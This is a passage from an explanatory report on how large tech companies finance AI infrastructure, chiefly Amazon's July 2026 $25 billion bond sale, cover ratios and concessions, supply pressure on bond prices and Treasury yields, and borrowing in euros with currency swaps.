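Alphabet has gone furthest. It bought back no stock in the third quarter, though it had a year earlier. In June it announced that it had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway. Alphabet's accounts show almost $50 billion from share sales in the second quarter and $12.4 billion in the third, so more than $20 billion of the total had apparently not arrived by the end of September.

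The dilution was modest. Alphabet's share price fell just over 11% after its October results, erasing about $280 billion of market value, which implies that the company had been worth around $2.5 trillion. The $84.8 billion of shares is a little over 3% of that. Unlike bonds, shares also never have to be repaid. By selling so many despite the dilution, Alphabet probably signaled that it didn't want to rely on debt for the whole buildout.

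Some investors were still unhappy. The technology analyst Luke Lango wrote that Alphabet was now using shareholders' money instead of its own cash, and that investors were punishing the company for it, according to Gerut. Lango attributed the problem to funding rather than weak demand, which is consistent with Google Cloud's revenue more than doubling that quarter.

Microsoft still returned $10.2 billion to shareholders through dividends and buybacks in the September quarter, when it earned $36.6 billion, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026).

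Meta may be preparing to use more stock. It plans to create a class of publicly traded non-voting shares in January 2027, partly to support investment and acquisitions. Selling them would give new investors a share of Meta's profit without weakening existing owners' control of the company. Alphabet has no buybacks left to cut, so it will have to cover any further increase in its shortfall with savings, bonds or more new shares.

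## How Amazon sold $25 billion of bonds on July 7, 2026

Amazon announced and priced its $25 billion bond sale in less than a day, on Tuesday, July 7. Investing.com's *Amazon secures $25 billion for AI buildout as bond demand cools* (2026) first appeared at 7:55 a.m. and included the final terms by 2:40 p.m.

Large companies sell bonds this quickly because bad news can spoil a sale while it is open. According to IFR's *Amazon makes market history with largest corporate bond sale ever* (2026), war in the Middle East had completely closed the market for new US corporate bonds the day before Amazon's previous dollar sale, of $37 billion in March. Once markets had steadied, Amazon announced that sale at about 7:30 a.m. New York time and set the price of the dollar bonds the same day.

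### From the opening offer to the final price

Barclays, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley ran the July sale. Lead banks find buyers, collect their orders and advise the company on price. As underwriters, they also buy the bonds from the company and resell them to investors. Banks earned $84.7 million on the March dollar sale, or about 0.23% of the amount raised. At that rate, fees on the July sale would have been about $57 million.

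The banks first announced eight groups of bonds, called tranches, and an opening spread for each. Banks usually set this spread higher than the company expects to pay, to attract investors. Transport Topics reported that the spread on Amazon's 40-year bonds fell by 20 basis points during the day, to about 125 basis points over Treasuries (US government bonds), so it must have opened at about 145.

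Fund managers then told the banks how many bonds they wanted. Until the banks fix the price, a fund can change or withdraw its order, and it can set a spread below which it won't buy. Some funds also ask for more than they want because they expect to receive only part of their order. A fund that wants $40 million of bonds and expects to get 40% of its order might ask for $100 million. The total in the order book can therefore be higher than the amount investors want to lend.

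Once the banks had plenty of orders, they cut the spread. A fund that requires at least 135 basis points, for example, will keep its order at 145 but withdraw it at 125. In July, orders peaked near $62 billion and fell to about $41 billion after the cut, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon launches $25B bond sale to fund AI infrastructure* (2026). In *US IG Wrap*, Hoffman and Laniyan quote a banker explaining similar withdrawals from an Amazon sale in November 2025: "As you bring it towards fair value, investors get more price sensitive."

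Amazon can lose some orders without harm, because it gains nothing from orders for bonds it isn't selling. Its banks want to stop cutting the yield while they still have more than enough buyers. If they cut it too far, the new bonds are likely to fall in price as soon as trading starts, and investors will remember that at the next sale.

After fixing the price, the banks divide the bonds among the remaining buyers, who pay a few days later. In November 2025 the wait was three business days, according to Amazon's term sheet on FinancialReports (2025).

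### The eight parts

Investing.com reported the size and final spread of each part. The last column below is the size multiplied by the spread, which is how much more Amazon pays each year than the US government would to borrow the same amount.

| Maturity | Amount | Spread over Treasuries | Extra interest per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years, floating rate | $0.75 billion | 58 basis points over SOFR | |
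| 3 years | $3.5 billion | 40 basis points | $14.0 million |
| 5 years | $4.25 billion | 55 basis points | $23.4 million |
| 7 years | $3.0 billion | 70 basis points | $21.0 million |
| 10 years | $4.5 billion | 80 basis points | $36.0 million |
| 20 years | $2.75 billion | 100 basis points | $27.5 million |
| 30 years | $4.0 billion | 110 basis points | $44.0 million |
| 40 years | $2.25 billion | 125 basis points | $28.1 million |

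(SOFR is the rate on overnight loans backed by Treasuries. The interest on the floating-rate bonds moves with it.)

Amazon pays an average of 80 basis points over Treasuries on the seven fixed-rate parts, which comes to $194 million a year. Their coupons range from 4.60% to 6.25%, according to Fi-Desk. The 6.25% coupon is presumably on the 40-year bonds, so about five percentage points of it would be the Treasury yield.

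Amazon's borrowing costs had risen since November 2025, when it sold three-year bonds with a 3.90% coupon and a spread of 30 basis points. If the 4.60% coupon belongs to July's three-year bonds, the rate rose by 70 basis points. Only 10 of those came from the wider spread, and nearly all the rest came from higher Treasury yields, which have little to do with Amazon. The spread on five-year bonds widened slightly more, from 40 to 55 basis points.

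### Two cover ratios for one sale

Reports of weak demand relied on the cover ratio, which is investors' orders divided by the amount of bonds sold. News outlets published two different ratios for the July sale. Gerut put it at 2.5, while GlobalCapital's *The hyperscaler hype could be fading* gave 1.6. Both are correct:

Peak orders: $62 billion ÷ $25 billion = 2.5

Final orders: $41 billion ÷ $25 billion = 1.6

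Gerut wrote that the ratio of orders to bonds sold had fallen to 2.5 in July from 3.2 in March, but only the March figure is based on final orders. TwentyFour Asset Management's *Can the bond market digest AI hyperscaler supply?* puts those at $118.7 billion. March orders had earlier reached about $126 billion, according to a Bloomberg story in Treasury & Risk. Comparing orders at the same stage of both sales would show a larger drop than Gerut reported.

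| Amazon dollar sale | Amount sold | Highest reported orders | Final orders | Cover at the high | Final cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $15 billion | about $80 billion | about $40 billion | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| March 2026 | $37 billion | about $126 billion | $118.7 billion | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| July 2026 | $25 billion | about $62 billion | about $41 billion | 2.5 | 1.6 |

The ratio of final orders to bonds sold halved between March and July. In March, investors kept nearly all their orders as the terms became less generous, and Amazon was able to sell more than the $25 billion to $30 billion it had first planned. In July, investors withdrew a third of their orders.

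Heavy withdrawals of orders aren't a bad sign on their own. Hoffman and Laniyan reported that investors withdrew about half their orders from the November sale, and the banker they quoted wasn't concerned. But that sale had started with orders for more than five times the bonds on offer.

Comparing Amazon with the market average of about four is also a little unfair because its sale was so large. A company selling $500 million of bonds needs $2 billion of orders to reach that ratio, while Amazon would have needed $100 billion. Even the celebrated March sale was below average. SpaceX's June sale is a better comparison because it was the same size. Its final orders came to about $73 billion, or 2.9 times the amount sold, according to an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界.

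Fortune (2026) reported a similar decline across the hyperscalers. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, calculated that their cover ratio fell from nearly 5 in February to below 2 in July. He published this on July 15, so the July figure may be based largely on Amazon's sale.

### The extra yield on the new bonds

A new bond usually has to yield slightly more than the company's existing bonds of similar maturity because it competes with them. This extra yield is called the new-issue concession.

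Amazon sold its new 20-year bonds at a spread of 100 basis points. It already had a bond due in 2046 with a 5.65% coupon. That bond's spread widened by about 21 basis points on July 7, to 97, according to trading data in 金融界's *AI融资“轰炸”债市！亚马逊(AMZN.US)250亿美元发债引发科技债抛售* (2026), so it must have started the day at about 76. Amazon therefore paid about 24 basis points more than the old bond's spread before the sale, but only 3 more than its spread afterward, because the old bond had fallen in price to match the new one.

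The earlier comparison is more useful because it shows the extra yield Amazon offered to attract $25 billion at once. Bank of America estimated this concession at 18 to 21 basis points on the longest bonds, and TwentyFour estimated it at 12 to 22 across all eight parts. Investment-grade borrowers had paid an average of only 4 basis points in 2026. In the fall of 2025, Alphabet and Meta paid 10 to 15, which the investment firm Janus Henderson attributed partly to the amount of debt investors expected in 2026. Andrzej Skiba, who runs US fixed income at BlueBay, had expected Amazon to pay the same.

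The cost is small for a company of Amazon's size. A concession of 20 basis points on the whole $25 billion would come to

$25 billion × 0.0020 = $50 million a year

Amazon's operations generate that much cash in about three hours. The annual cost falls as the shorter bonds mature, and the total for all the bonds is about $730 million over 40 years.

Investors still paid attention to the concession because it is evidence of what later borrowing will cost. Goldman Sachs expected the five hyperscalers to sell $400 billion of bonds in 2027, and another 20 basis points on that amount would cost them $800 million a year. Fitch rated Amazon's new bonds AA-, its fourth-highest grade. If a borrower that safe has to pay extra to find enough buyers, companies with weaker finances will probably have to pay more.

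The concession also helps show that the low cover ratio reflected weak demand. Amazon's banks could have driven away otherwise keen investors by cutting the spread too aggressively, but that would have left a small concession. Amazon's was three to five times the market average even after the cut. Investors left although the new bonds still paid unusually well compared with Amazon's old ones, which is much better evidence of weak demand than the order book alone.

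### What happened to existing bonds

Other hyperscaler bonds lost value the same day, with spreads widening by 6 to 15 basis points, according to Bank of America. The spread on an Alphabet bond due in 2066 widened by about 12 basis points, to 98. The spread on Amazon's own 2046 bond widened more, by 21 basis points. That would lower the price of a $1,000 bond by about $24 if it had been trading at face value and Treasury yields had not changed.

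The ten-year Treasury yield rose by 8 basis points that day, and Bank of America thought Amazon's sale had contributed. The sale was probably only part of the reason, because the Treasury market is very large.

Many investors sold old technology bonds to raise money for the new ones. John Lloyd, who heads multi-sector credit at Janus Henderson, compared this to selling one house to buy another, according to 金融界. He added that, unlike houses, these bonds were already plentiful, and most portfolios were close to full. He didn't think the lower prices meant the companies' finances had worsened.

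### How investors and analysts read the sale

Assessments of the order book differed widely. SiliconANGLE wrote that demand "ran hot", while GlobalCapital said the result was underwhelming for Amazon, though it would have been a triumph for most borrowers. Bank of America's analysts called the sale a "surprise" and expected it to add to the uncertainty over how much more the hyperscalers would borrow. They wrote that "investors are pushing back", but didn't consider the pushback very significant because investors already expected heavy spending and overall demand remained strong.

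Amazon raised the full amount it sought. The investors who held back were mostly concerned about how many more bonds were coming. Brij Khurana, a portfolio manager at Wellington Management, said buyers didn't want too much of any one company's debt when that company might sell more in a few months, according to 金融界. One investor told GlobalCapital that buyers were increasingly willing to wait for cheaper bonds in later sales. Waiting makes sense for each fund, but it raises the interest the company has to pay to borrow now.

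The Star's *Amazon's mega bond sale is cheap* (2026) had already raised this worry in March, arguing that Amazon was pricing its bonds cheaply because there were so many of them. By July, investors had also seen SpaceX's new bonds drop soon after the June sale, which is unlikely to have encouraged them to buy into another $25 billion offering. TwentyFour noted that bond sales are usually slower in summer, so the season may also explain a little of the weakness.

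There is less evidence that investors doubted Amazon's ability to pay. TrendForce's *AI Capital Expenditure Floods the Bond Market* (2026) reported that orders for the five-year bonds were about 20% higher than for the 30-year bonds, and attributed the difference to caution about the distant future. But Amazon also sold slightly more five-year bonds. Adjusting for that cuts the difference to about 13%, which is too small to conclude much from.

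Amazon might have paid a smaller concession if it had split the borrowing into several sales. But Dan Mead, who heads investment-grade underwriting at Bank of America, argued that companies with very large needs do better by selling bonds only once or twice a year, because this lowers their costs and exposes them to fewer bad days in the market. Some investors also like very large bonds because they are easier to trade. However, Amazon's sale brought the number of technology bond sales of at least $25 billion in 2026 to seven, more than in the previous six years combined, so investors had less reason to treat each one as a rare opportunity.

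### Whether Amazon stopped borrowing

Amazon could discourage investors from waiting by telling them that no more bonds were coming, but reports differ on what it said. SiliconANGLE wrote that Amazon had told its underwriters it didn't plan to borrow again in 2026. Bloomberg's sources limited this to dollar borrowing and added that any further dollar sales would be "opportunistic".

Amazon borrowed again in September, raising £4.25 billion in its first sale of bonds in British pounds, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN)’s Debut Sterling Bond Sale Prices Bigger* (2026). Final orders were about 2.5 times the amount sold, well above July's 1.6 times but below the demand for Alphabet's first sterling bond sale in February.

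The sterling sale contradicts SiliconANGLE's version of the assurance but not Bloomberg's. Amazon appears not to have sold any more dollar bonds through at least September, but it is less clear whether it sold any later in the year. A new dollar sale wouldn't necessarily have violated the assurance, since a company can describe almost any sale as opportunistic. Investors also had good reason not to rely on the assurance, because later in July Amazon raised its 2026 spending plan by about $20 billion, nearly as much as it had just borrowed.

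## How heavy supply lowers bond prices

Amazon's July sale pushed down the prices of other hyperscalers' bonds, although nothing that day had made those companies less able to pay. A week later, JPMorgan strategists attributed the wider spreads to investors "trying to rationally price in an accelerating pace of issuance", according to *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* (Ma, 2026). Prices can fall because there are more similar bonds than investors have room for in their portfolios, even if everyone expects the borrowers to pay in full.

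### Why investors run out of room

Many bond funds limit how much they lend to any one company, so that a single default can't do too much damage. Suppose a $10 billion fund can put at most 2%, or $200 million, into one company's bonds, and it already holds $120 million of Amazon's. If Amazon's debt doubles, the fund would need to hold $240 million to keep the same share of that debt, which is $40 million over its limit. Another investor has to buy those bonds, and will probably want a higher yield because it could have bought more at the old yield and chose not to.

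Indexes cause a similar problem. A bond index is a list of bonds, weighted by the amount outstanding, that investors use to judge a fund's performance. If Amazon makes up 1% of the index and 2% of a fund, the manager has bet on Amazon and will look bad if Amazon's bonds do poorly. New bonds typically join an index at the end of the month, so a manager who buys on the day of the sale moves away from the index until it adds them. Funds that copy the index can also wait until then to buy.

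Index funds eventually buy the new bonds, and the amounts could be large. Quartz (2026) reported a projection by Torsten Slok of Apollo that paying for 20% of AI capital expenditure with investment-grade bonds would lift Google from the 67th-largest borrower in the index to the eighth. But a fund that has already reached its own limit cannot buy more, even if a company's weight in the index rises.

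A fund with no room for a new bond has to sell something, often an older bond from the same company or a rival, before it can buy. It usually sells to a dealer, a bank that buys bonds and holds them until it finds another buyer. Dealers tie up money in the bonds they hold and lose money if prices fall, so they offer less when they already hold a lot.

In the week of Amazon's record March sale, companies sold $115 billion of investment-grade bonds, while investment-grade funds took in about $7 billion of new money and dealers' bond holdings grew by $14.3 billion, according to AllMind AI's *BofA raises hyperscaler issuance forecast on Amazon bond sale* (2026). Insurers and pension funds also buy bonds, and investors reinvest the interest they receive, so the $7 billion was only part of the money available. A large exchange-traded fund that holds investment-grade bonds lost 1.8% that week, though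 the war in the Middle East was also moving markets.

Prices can also fall before a sale. BNY's *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand* (2026) notes that a company's existing bonds usually weaken as investors start to expect new ones. The investment firm Sage Advisory told Reuters that each very large sale in 2026 had widened spreads, which then steadied and narrowed part of the way back.

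Supply doesn't explain every wider spread. The Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* attributes the rising price of credit default swaps on hyperscalers, which pay out if the borrower defaults, to both the volume of debt and uncertainty about whether the projects will pay off. Five-year swaps on Oracle cost about 150 basis points a year in June 2026, up from around 30 a year earlier, according to BNN Bloomberg (2026). Meta's longer bonds traded in July like those of many BBB companies, despite its AA- rating. Aviva Investors (2026) put this down to Meta's heavy spending, its narrower business and doubts about how it will make money from AI, which are concerns about the company rather than the supply of its bonds.

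### Duration

How much an investor loses when yields rise depends on the bond's duration, which is roughly the percentage its price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point:

Change in price (%) ≈ −duration × change in yield (percentage points)

The ten-year bond with a 5% coupon described earlier has a duration of 7.7 when it trades at face value. If its yield rises by half a point, the formula gives a loss of 3.9%, compared with 3.8% in the exact calculation. The two differ slightly because duration changes as the yield moves.

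A 30-year bond with a coupon a little under 6% has a duration of about 14. If its yield rises by 22 basis points, or 0.22 percentage points, the price changes by about

−14 × 0.22 = −3.08%

A $1,000 bond is then worth about $969. The loss equals roughly six months of interest, which is a lot for an investor who bought the bond for safety. A three-year bond has a duration of only about 2.7, so the same rise in yield lowers its price by 0.6%.

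Duration also helps compare how much interest-rate risk different bond sales bring to the market. A billion dollars of 30-year bonds brings about five times as much as a billion dollars of three-year bonds. Through late May, the hyperscalers accounted for 13% of new ten-year investment-grade bonds in dollars but more than 30% of 30-year ones, according to Karoui's *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield*, written for the bond manager PIMCO. Other companies partly offset this by selling fewer long bonds. Less than 10% of their new supply was 30-year bonds, the lowest share in several years.

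### What prices showed by July

Murugaboopathy compared the bonds that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle sold in 2026 with those they sold in 2025. The median spread rose by about 10 basis points in each of three maturity groups.

| Maturity | Median spread in 2025 | Median spread in 2026, to July 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 years | 30 basis points | 40 basis points |
| 5 to 7 years | 50 basis points | 60 basis points |
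| More than 20 years | 108.5 basis points | 118 basis points |

The two years contain different bonds, so a change in who was borrowing could have moved the medians. But spreads rose even though the mix of borrowers probably got slightly safer. Oracle, which pays the highest spreads, sold at least $18 billion of the $108 billion in 2025, or 17%, and $25 billion of the $194 billion in 2026, or 13%.

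The same analysis found that 78 of 91 bonds from 2026 with comparable prices had a higher yield on July 28 than when the companies sold them. The median increase was about 22 basis points, which amounts to the 3% loss calculated above for a 30-year bond and a much smaller loss for shorter ones.

This is weaker evidence about supply than it appears, because it compares yields rather than spreads. According to Karoui's figures, the ten-year Treasury yield rose by 51 basis points between February 27 and May 27. Most investment-grade bonds sold early in the year would therefore have lost value by July, including those of companies with no connection to AI. The rise in median spreads, which excludes the movement in Treasuries, is about half as large.

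The median new-issue concession rose from 2.25 basis points in 2025 to 12 in 2026, though the latest reading rests on a single Amazon deal. BNY's figures for long bonds, which cover other borrowers too, give some support for an increase. Nvidia paid only 5 basis points in mid-June, while Amazon in July and Google in early August each paid more than 20. The increase over the summer looks real, but the exact median deserves little weight.

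The evidence from order books is less consistent. Slok's cover ratio for hyperscalers fell from nearly 5 to below 2, but according to Ma, the ratio for investment-grade bonds in general fell by only about half a point over the same period. Investors had therefore not lost interest in corporate bonds as a whole. Apollo (2026) concluded that hyperscalers might have to offer wider spreads.

BNY, however, found that cover ratios on hyperscaler bonds of 20 years or more were modestly higher in August than at the start of the year. Amazon's July sale was the big exception, with a ratio as low as 1.4. BNY acknowledges that its trend depends heavily on which company sold when. Apollo's chart has the same problem. Its decline would probably have looked less steep if Apollo had published a month later, after Google's August bonds, which were much better received.

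### Whether AI debt raises Treasury yields

For much of 2026, rising Treasury yields hurt owners of hyperscaler bonds more than wider spreads did. By September, Treasury yields had reached their highest level since 2008, according to most accounts because of inflation and the prospect of higher central bank interest rates. Some investors think AI borrowing has also contributed. If so, the hyperscalers are raising borrowing costs for governments and homebuyers as well as for themselves.

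Pension funds and insurers buy long bonds because they have to make payments decades from now. TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* points out that $5 billion or $6 billion of new 30-year bonds from Amazon or Alphabet compete with 30-year Treasuries for that money. Banks add to the pressure on Treasury prices because when they buy a corporate bond, they often sell a Treasury of the same maturity to earn the spread without betting on interest rates. BNY found that banks and broker-dealers had reduced their long Treasury holdings by 12% in 2026 while adding 9% to their investment-grade corporate bonds. But investment managers bought many more Treasuries.

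MSCI, the index and research company, accepts this argument in *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (September 2026) but expects the effect to weaken. Hyperscaler bonds compete most with Treasuries when the two are close substitutes, as they were for some investors when the safest hyperscalers paid very low spreads. As spreads widen toward normal corporate levels, hyperscaler bonds become less like Treasuries and draw less money away from them. MSCI adds that the amount of AI debt could still push up all yields, but it expects two constraints on further borrowing: wider spreads make debt more expensive for the companies, and banks may be close to the most hyperscaler business they can take on. The default swaps banks buy to stay within their limits have risen in price even more than bond spreads have.

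MSCI's point about substitutes is weaker for the longest bonds. A pension fund that needs 30-year payments gets them from an Amazon bond whether the spread is 95 or 115 basis points, and it then needs fewer Treasuries. MSCI itself notes that government and corporate bonds still compete directly for money from funds that follow a broad index of both. It also cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas that AI companies' bonds matter more than banks' bonds because banks usually swap their fixed payments for floating ones, which takes the interest-rate risk back out of the market, while AI companies keep the fixed rate. Srini Ramaswamy, an economist at the Dallas Fed, estimated in June that AI-related borrowing supplied about 15% as much duration as all Treasury borrowing, and called that "a huge number".

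The brakes hadn't done much by early November, when four hyperscalers sold $50 billion of bonds in about a week.

The measured effect of AI borrowing on Treasury yields is still small. Karoui attributed 38 points of the 51-point rise in the ten-year yield to changed expectations about short-term interest rates. The other 13 came from the term premium, the extra yield investors want for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones. Heavy supply of long bonds should raise the term premium. But even if AI borrowing had caused all 13 points, about three-quarters of the rise in the yield would have had other causes.

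Leilei Lu and Fan Xia, economists at AMRO, a research office for East and Southeast Asian governments, tried to isolate the effect by studying the days when hyperscalers announced 14 bond sales between January 2023 and October 2026. The ten-year Treasury yield rose about 3.8 basis points more on those days than on other days, according to Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026). The term premium rose about 2.5 basis points more, while expected short-term rates and expected inflation barely moved, which fits the supply explanation. The amounts are also large enough to matter, since the five companies sold around $160 billion of dollar bonds in the first three quarters of 2026, a fifth of what the Treasury raised from bonds of ten years or more.

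Those increases almost certainly didn't last. Lu and Xia cite BIS research suggesting that the effect fades quickly. If every increase had lasted, the 14 sales would have raised the ten-year yield by about half a percentage point. Lu and Xia also warn that their sample is small. Companies prefer to sell on days when investors feel confident, and Treasury yields often rise on such days anyway because fewer people want the safest assets, so the true effect could be smaller than 3.8 basis points. It could also be larger, because traders often see a big sale coming and react before the announcement.

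### The case that the market can absorb the debt

Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at JPMorgan Asset Management, argued in September that the market could fully absorb the new bonds and that six large cloud companies could comfortably add about $1.5 trillion of debt, according to 金融界's *AI基建“烧钱”或达5.5万亿美元* (2026). The six companies' bonds made up about 5% of the US investment-grade index, double their share two years earlier.

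Most hyperscalers owe little compared with what they earn. Quartz cites estimates from M&G Investments that most hyperscalers' debt will remain at 0.4 to 0.7 times their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, against just under three times for the average investment-grade borrower. Their earnings have also grown by nearly as much as their debt. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) counts $365 billion of added hyperscaler debt since the end of 2024 and $323 billion of added yearly earnings on the same measure. Brill runs North American investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco, which may own some of these bonds.

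High Treasury yields also help because they attract insurers and other buyers who care more about total yield than the spread, though they hurt existing bondholders. Brill puts investment-grade yields near the top fifth of their range over the past decade.

All this is good evidence that most of the companies can repay. Whether investors have room for the bonds is a separate question, and a strong balance sheet doesn't answer it. M&G's figures, as Quartz reports them, imply an investment-grade market of about $8.6 trillion in late 2025. Five percent of that is $430 billion. If the six companies added $1.5 trillion in dollar bonds and nobody else's debt changed, their share would become

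(430 + 1,500) ÷ (8,600 + 1,500) = 19%

A fund matching the index would then have almost a fifth of its money in six companies, all making the same bet on AI. The true share would be lower, since other companies will borrow too and the hyperscalers can sell bonds in other currencies. But many funds would reach their limits long before their share got to a fifth.

In *The AI Buildout Is Expanding the Role of Private IG*, Slok (2026) estimates that AI companies and their suppliers could support more than $2 trillion of additional investment-grade debt based on their finances alone, but that public markets might absorb less than $1 trillion of it through 2030 because of limits on concentration and ratings. Slok's firm, Apollo, and JPMorgan both have something to gain from their forecasts. Apollo arranges private loans, which companies will need more of if the public market fills up, while JPMorgan's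 investment bank earns fees from selling hyperscaler bonds.

### Spreads and order books from August to early December

Investors kept buying after July. Google's sale in early August had a strong order book. On October 29, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds in its first US bond sale since 2017, and investors ordered more than four times that amount, according to Söderlund (2026), in *Storslam för Microsoft*. Even if orders peaked at that level, they were far above the 2.5 times that Amazon's reached at their peak in July. A week later, Ehsan (2026), in *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros*, described a record order book for Meta's first euro bonds. So far, investors have absorbed the debt, as Aliaga claimed they would, and the collapse in demand that some people saw in the July cover ratios didn't happen.

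But the companies had to offer extra yield to attract those orders. Google's August bonds drew plenty of buyers with a concession of more than 20 basis points, about as large as Amazon's. A healthy cover ratio with a concession that large doesn't mean that demand has recovered to its February level.

Microsoft, one of only two US companies with the top AAA rating, paid 45 basis points over Treasuries on its five-year bonds, 65 on the ten-year and 95 on the 30-year, according to *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans* (Atkins, 2026). These spreads were 10 to 15 points lower than Amazon's in July. But in November 2025 Amazon, which has a lower rating, paid only 40 points on its five-year bonds. Microsoft is the safer borrower and has sold far fewer bonds, so fear of default can't easily explain why it paid a higher spread a year later.

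Microsoft's older bonds weakened too. The spread on one due in 2057 was 74 basis points in the week of the sale, about 15 more than at the start of October. The new bonds slipped another 2 to 3 points the next day, after disappointing results from Amazon and Intel.

The pressure on bond prices has mostly been limited to AI borrowers. A PIMCO analysis from August on Advisor Perspectives (2026) found that the share of the dollar investment-grade market whose spreads had widened by more than 30 basis points relative to the index in two months was the highest since April 2025, when new US tariffs shook markets. The index's own spread was still close to its tightest level. By late September, BNN Bloomberg's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) described a market split in two, with investors cautious about AI companies but competing for the bonds of banks and industrial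 firms.

In October, the average spread on investment-grade bonds worldwide widened to 129 basis points, the most since May 2025, after Meta disclosed that it was considering raising hundreds of billions of dollars over several years. Higher oil prices and political trouble in France also contributed. The US average was 87 basis points, well below its ten-year average of about 109, according to Wallstreetcn's *全球投资级企业债利差创一年半新高* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. TwentyFour Asset Management had put the US figure at 76 in the summer. Travis King, who heads US investment-grade credit at Voya Investment Management, said the market looked calm at the index level but was a mess underneath. He suggested that good results from technology companies might only lead them to spend more.

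Default protection also cost more for Oracle's debt than for Meta's. In late October, it was about 275 basis points a year for Oracle, nearly double the June level, and 116 for Meta, according to InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026).

It isn't clear whether the wider market had recovered by December. Brill wrote on November 30 that US investment-grade spreads were in the high 70s and that heavy supply hadn't affected the broader market. That would mean most of October's widening had reversed. But his article describes Microsoft as the only major hyperscaler not to have issued debt in 2026. That stopped being true on October 29, so the spread figure may be a month or more out of date.

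On either reading, hyperscalers can still sell as many bonds as they want, at spreads that are higher than a year ago but low by historical standards. Apollo was right that they would have to pay more, but the extra cost remains small for companies of this size. The market will probably face a harder test in 2027. John Lloyd of Janus Henderson expects AI-related debt sales to approach $1 trillion that year. He thinks the market should be able to absorb them, but with sharp price swings.

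## Borrowing in euros and other currencies

Alphabet sold $45 billion of bonds in dollars and $35.8 billion in other currencies in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026). In 2024, the hyperscalers sold bonds only in dollars, according to The Next Web. By June 2026, bonds in other currencies made up 30% of their bond funding, double the earlier share, according to a Bank of America count reported by Bahceli for Reuters.

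### Why American companies sell bonds abroad

Hyperscalers borrow in euros and other currencies mainly to reach new buyers. Many American funds already hold nearly as much hyperscaler debt as they can, while European funds started 2026 with very little. *Big tech, big debt*, a blog post by European Central Bank (ECB) staff, puts the technology sector's weight in euro bond indexes at about a third of its weight in comparable US ones (Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues, 2026). Some European managers want to close that gap. Bahceli reported that Nicolas Forest, chief investment officer at the fund manager Candriam, was buying the euro bonds for that reason.

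European insurers and pension funds also look for long bonds from very safe borrowers, but European companies sell few of them. Most of those companies are rated between A and BBB, while Alphabet and Amazon are in the AA range.

Selling bonds abroad also lets a company wait longer between dollar bond sales, according to John Servidea, co-head of investment-grade finance at JPMorgan. JPMorgan earns fees on these deals, but his reasoning is sound, because frequent sales were part of what bothered buyers of Amazon's dollar bonds in July.

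Interest rates abroad can look very low. In February 2026, Alphabet sold bonds due in 2029 in British pounds and Swiss francs. The sterling bonds have a coupon of 4.125% and the franc bonds 0.427%, according to *Alphabet in Record Inaugural £5.5 Billion and CHF 3.055 Billion Bonds Issuances* (2026), an announcement from Alphabet's law firm, Cleary Gottlieb. Because Alphabet owes both debts, nearly all the difference comes from the currencies.

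A company with income in a foreign currency can also pay interest in that currency with little exchange-rate risk. Meta owes about €479 million a year in interest on the euro bonds it sold in November. That is $536 million at $1.12 to the euro, roughly the rate at the time. If the euro rises to $1.25, the interest rises to $598 million, but the euros Meta earns from European advertisers are also worth more dollars. Giulio Baratta of BNP Paribas, which led deals for Alphabet and Amazon, told Reuters that the companies were mostly keeping the money in the currency they had borrowed.

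### How a currency swap works

A company that needs dollars can still sell a euro bond and remove the exchange-rate risk with a currency swap, a contract in which it and a bank exchange payments in two currencies. In an invented example, a company sells €1 billion of five-year bonds with a 3.5% coupon when a euro costs $1.15.

| Date | Company pays the bank | Bank pays the company |
|---|---|---|
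| Start | €1 billion | $1.15 billion |
| Each year | $57.5 million | €35 million |
| End of year five | $1.15 billion | €1 billion |

The company gives the bank the euros it has just borrowed and gets dollars in return. Each year the bank supplies the €35 million in interest that the company owes its bondholders, and at the end it supplies the €1 billion to repay them. The final exchange uses the same rate as the first, however much the euro has moved. In effect, the company has a dollar loan at 5%.

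The coupon was 3.5%, so the swap has added 1.5 percentage points. To see why, suppose the safe interest rate is 2.8% in euros and 4.3% in dollars. If companies could borrow at the euro rate and get dollars with no further cost, anyone could borrow €100 million for a year, change it into $115 million and invest that at 4.3%. The investor would end the year with $119.9 million and owe €102.8 million. To prevent a free profit, the price agreed today for buying euros in a year's time has to be about

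$119.9 million ÷ €102.8 million = $1.167

That is 1.5% more than a euro costs today, which cancels the saving on interest. The swap spreads the same adjustment over five years.

What survives the swap is the company's own spread. In the example, it pays 0.7 percentage points more than the safe euro rate, so after the swap it pays about 0.7 points more than the safe dollar rate:

Hedged cost of the euro bond ≈ 4.3% + 0.7% = 5.0%

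(The exact figure is a few hundredths higher, and companies also pay a small premium when many of them want to turn euros into dollars at once.)

If the company could have sold an ordinary dollar bond at a spread of 0.55 points, it would have paid 4.85%. The euro bond costs about $1.7 million a year more than that, despite its much lower coupon.

### Whether foreign bonds have been cheaper

A US company that borrows in euros and swaps into dollars saves money only if investors accept a lower spread in euros, because the swap cancels the difference in interest rates. Morningstar's *How Amazon and Alphabet Are Borrowing Billions in Europe for AI* states that US companies save money this way, but wrongly attributes the saving to the difference in interest rates.

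The evidence on spreads mostly suggests the opposite. Morningstar's own article quotes Sven Wagner, a portfolio manager at the Swiss firm Swisscanto, who found that Amazon's first franc bonds had spreads close to those on its euro bonds and "clearly above USD". With the cost of swapping into dollars included, the franc bonds probably cost Amazon more than dollar bonds would have.

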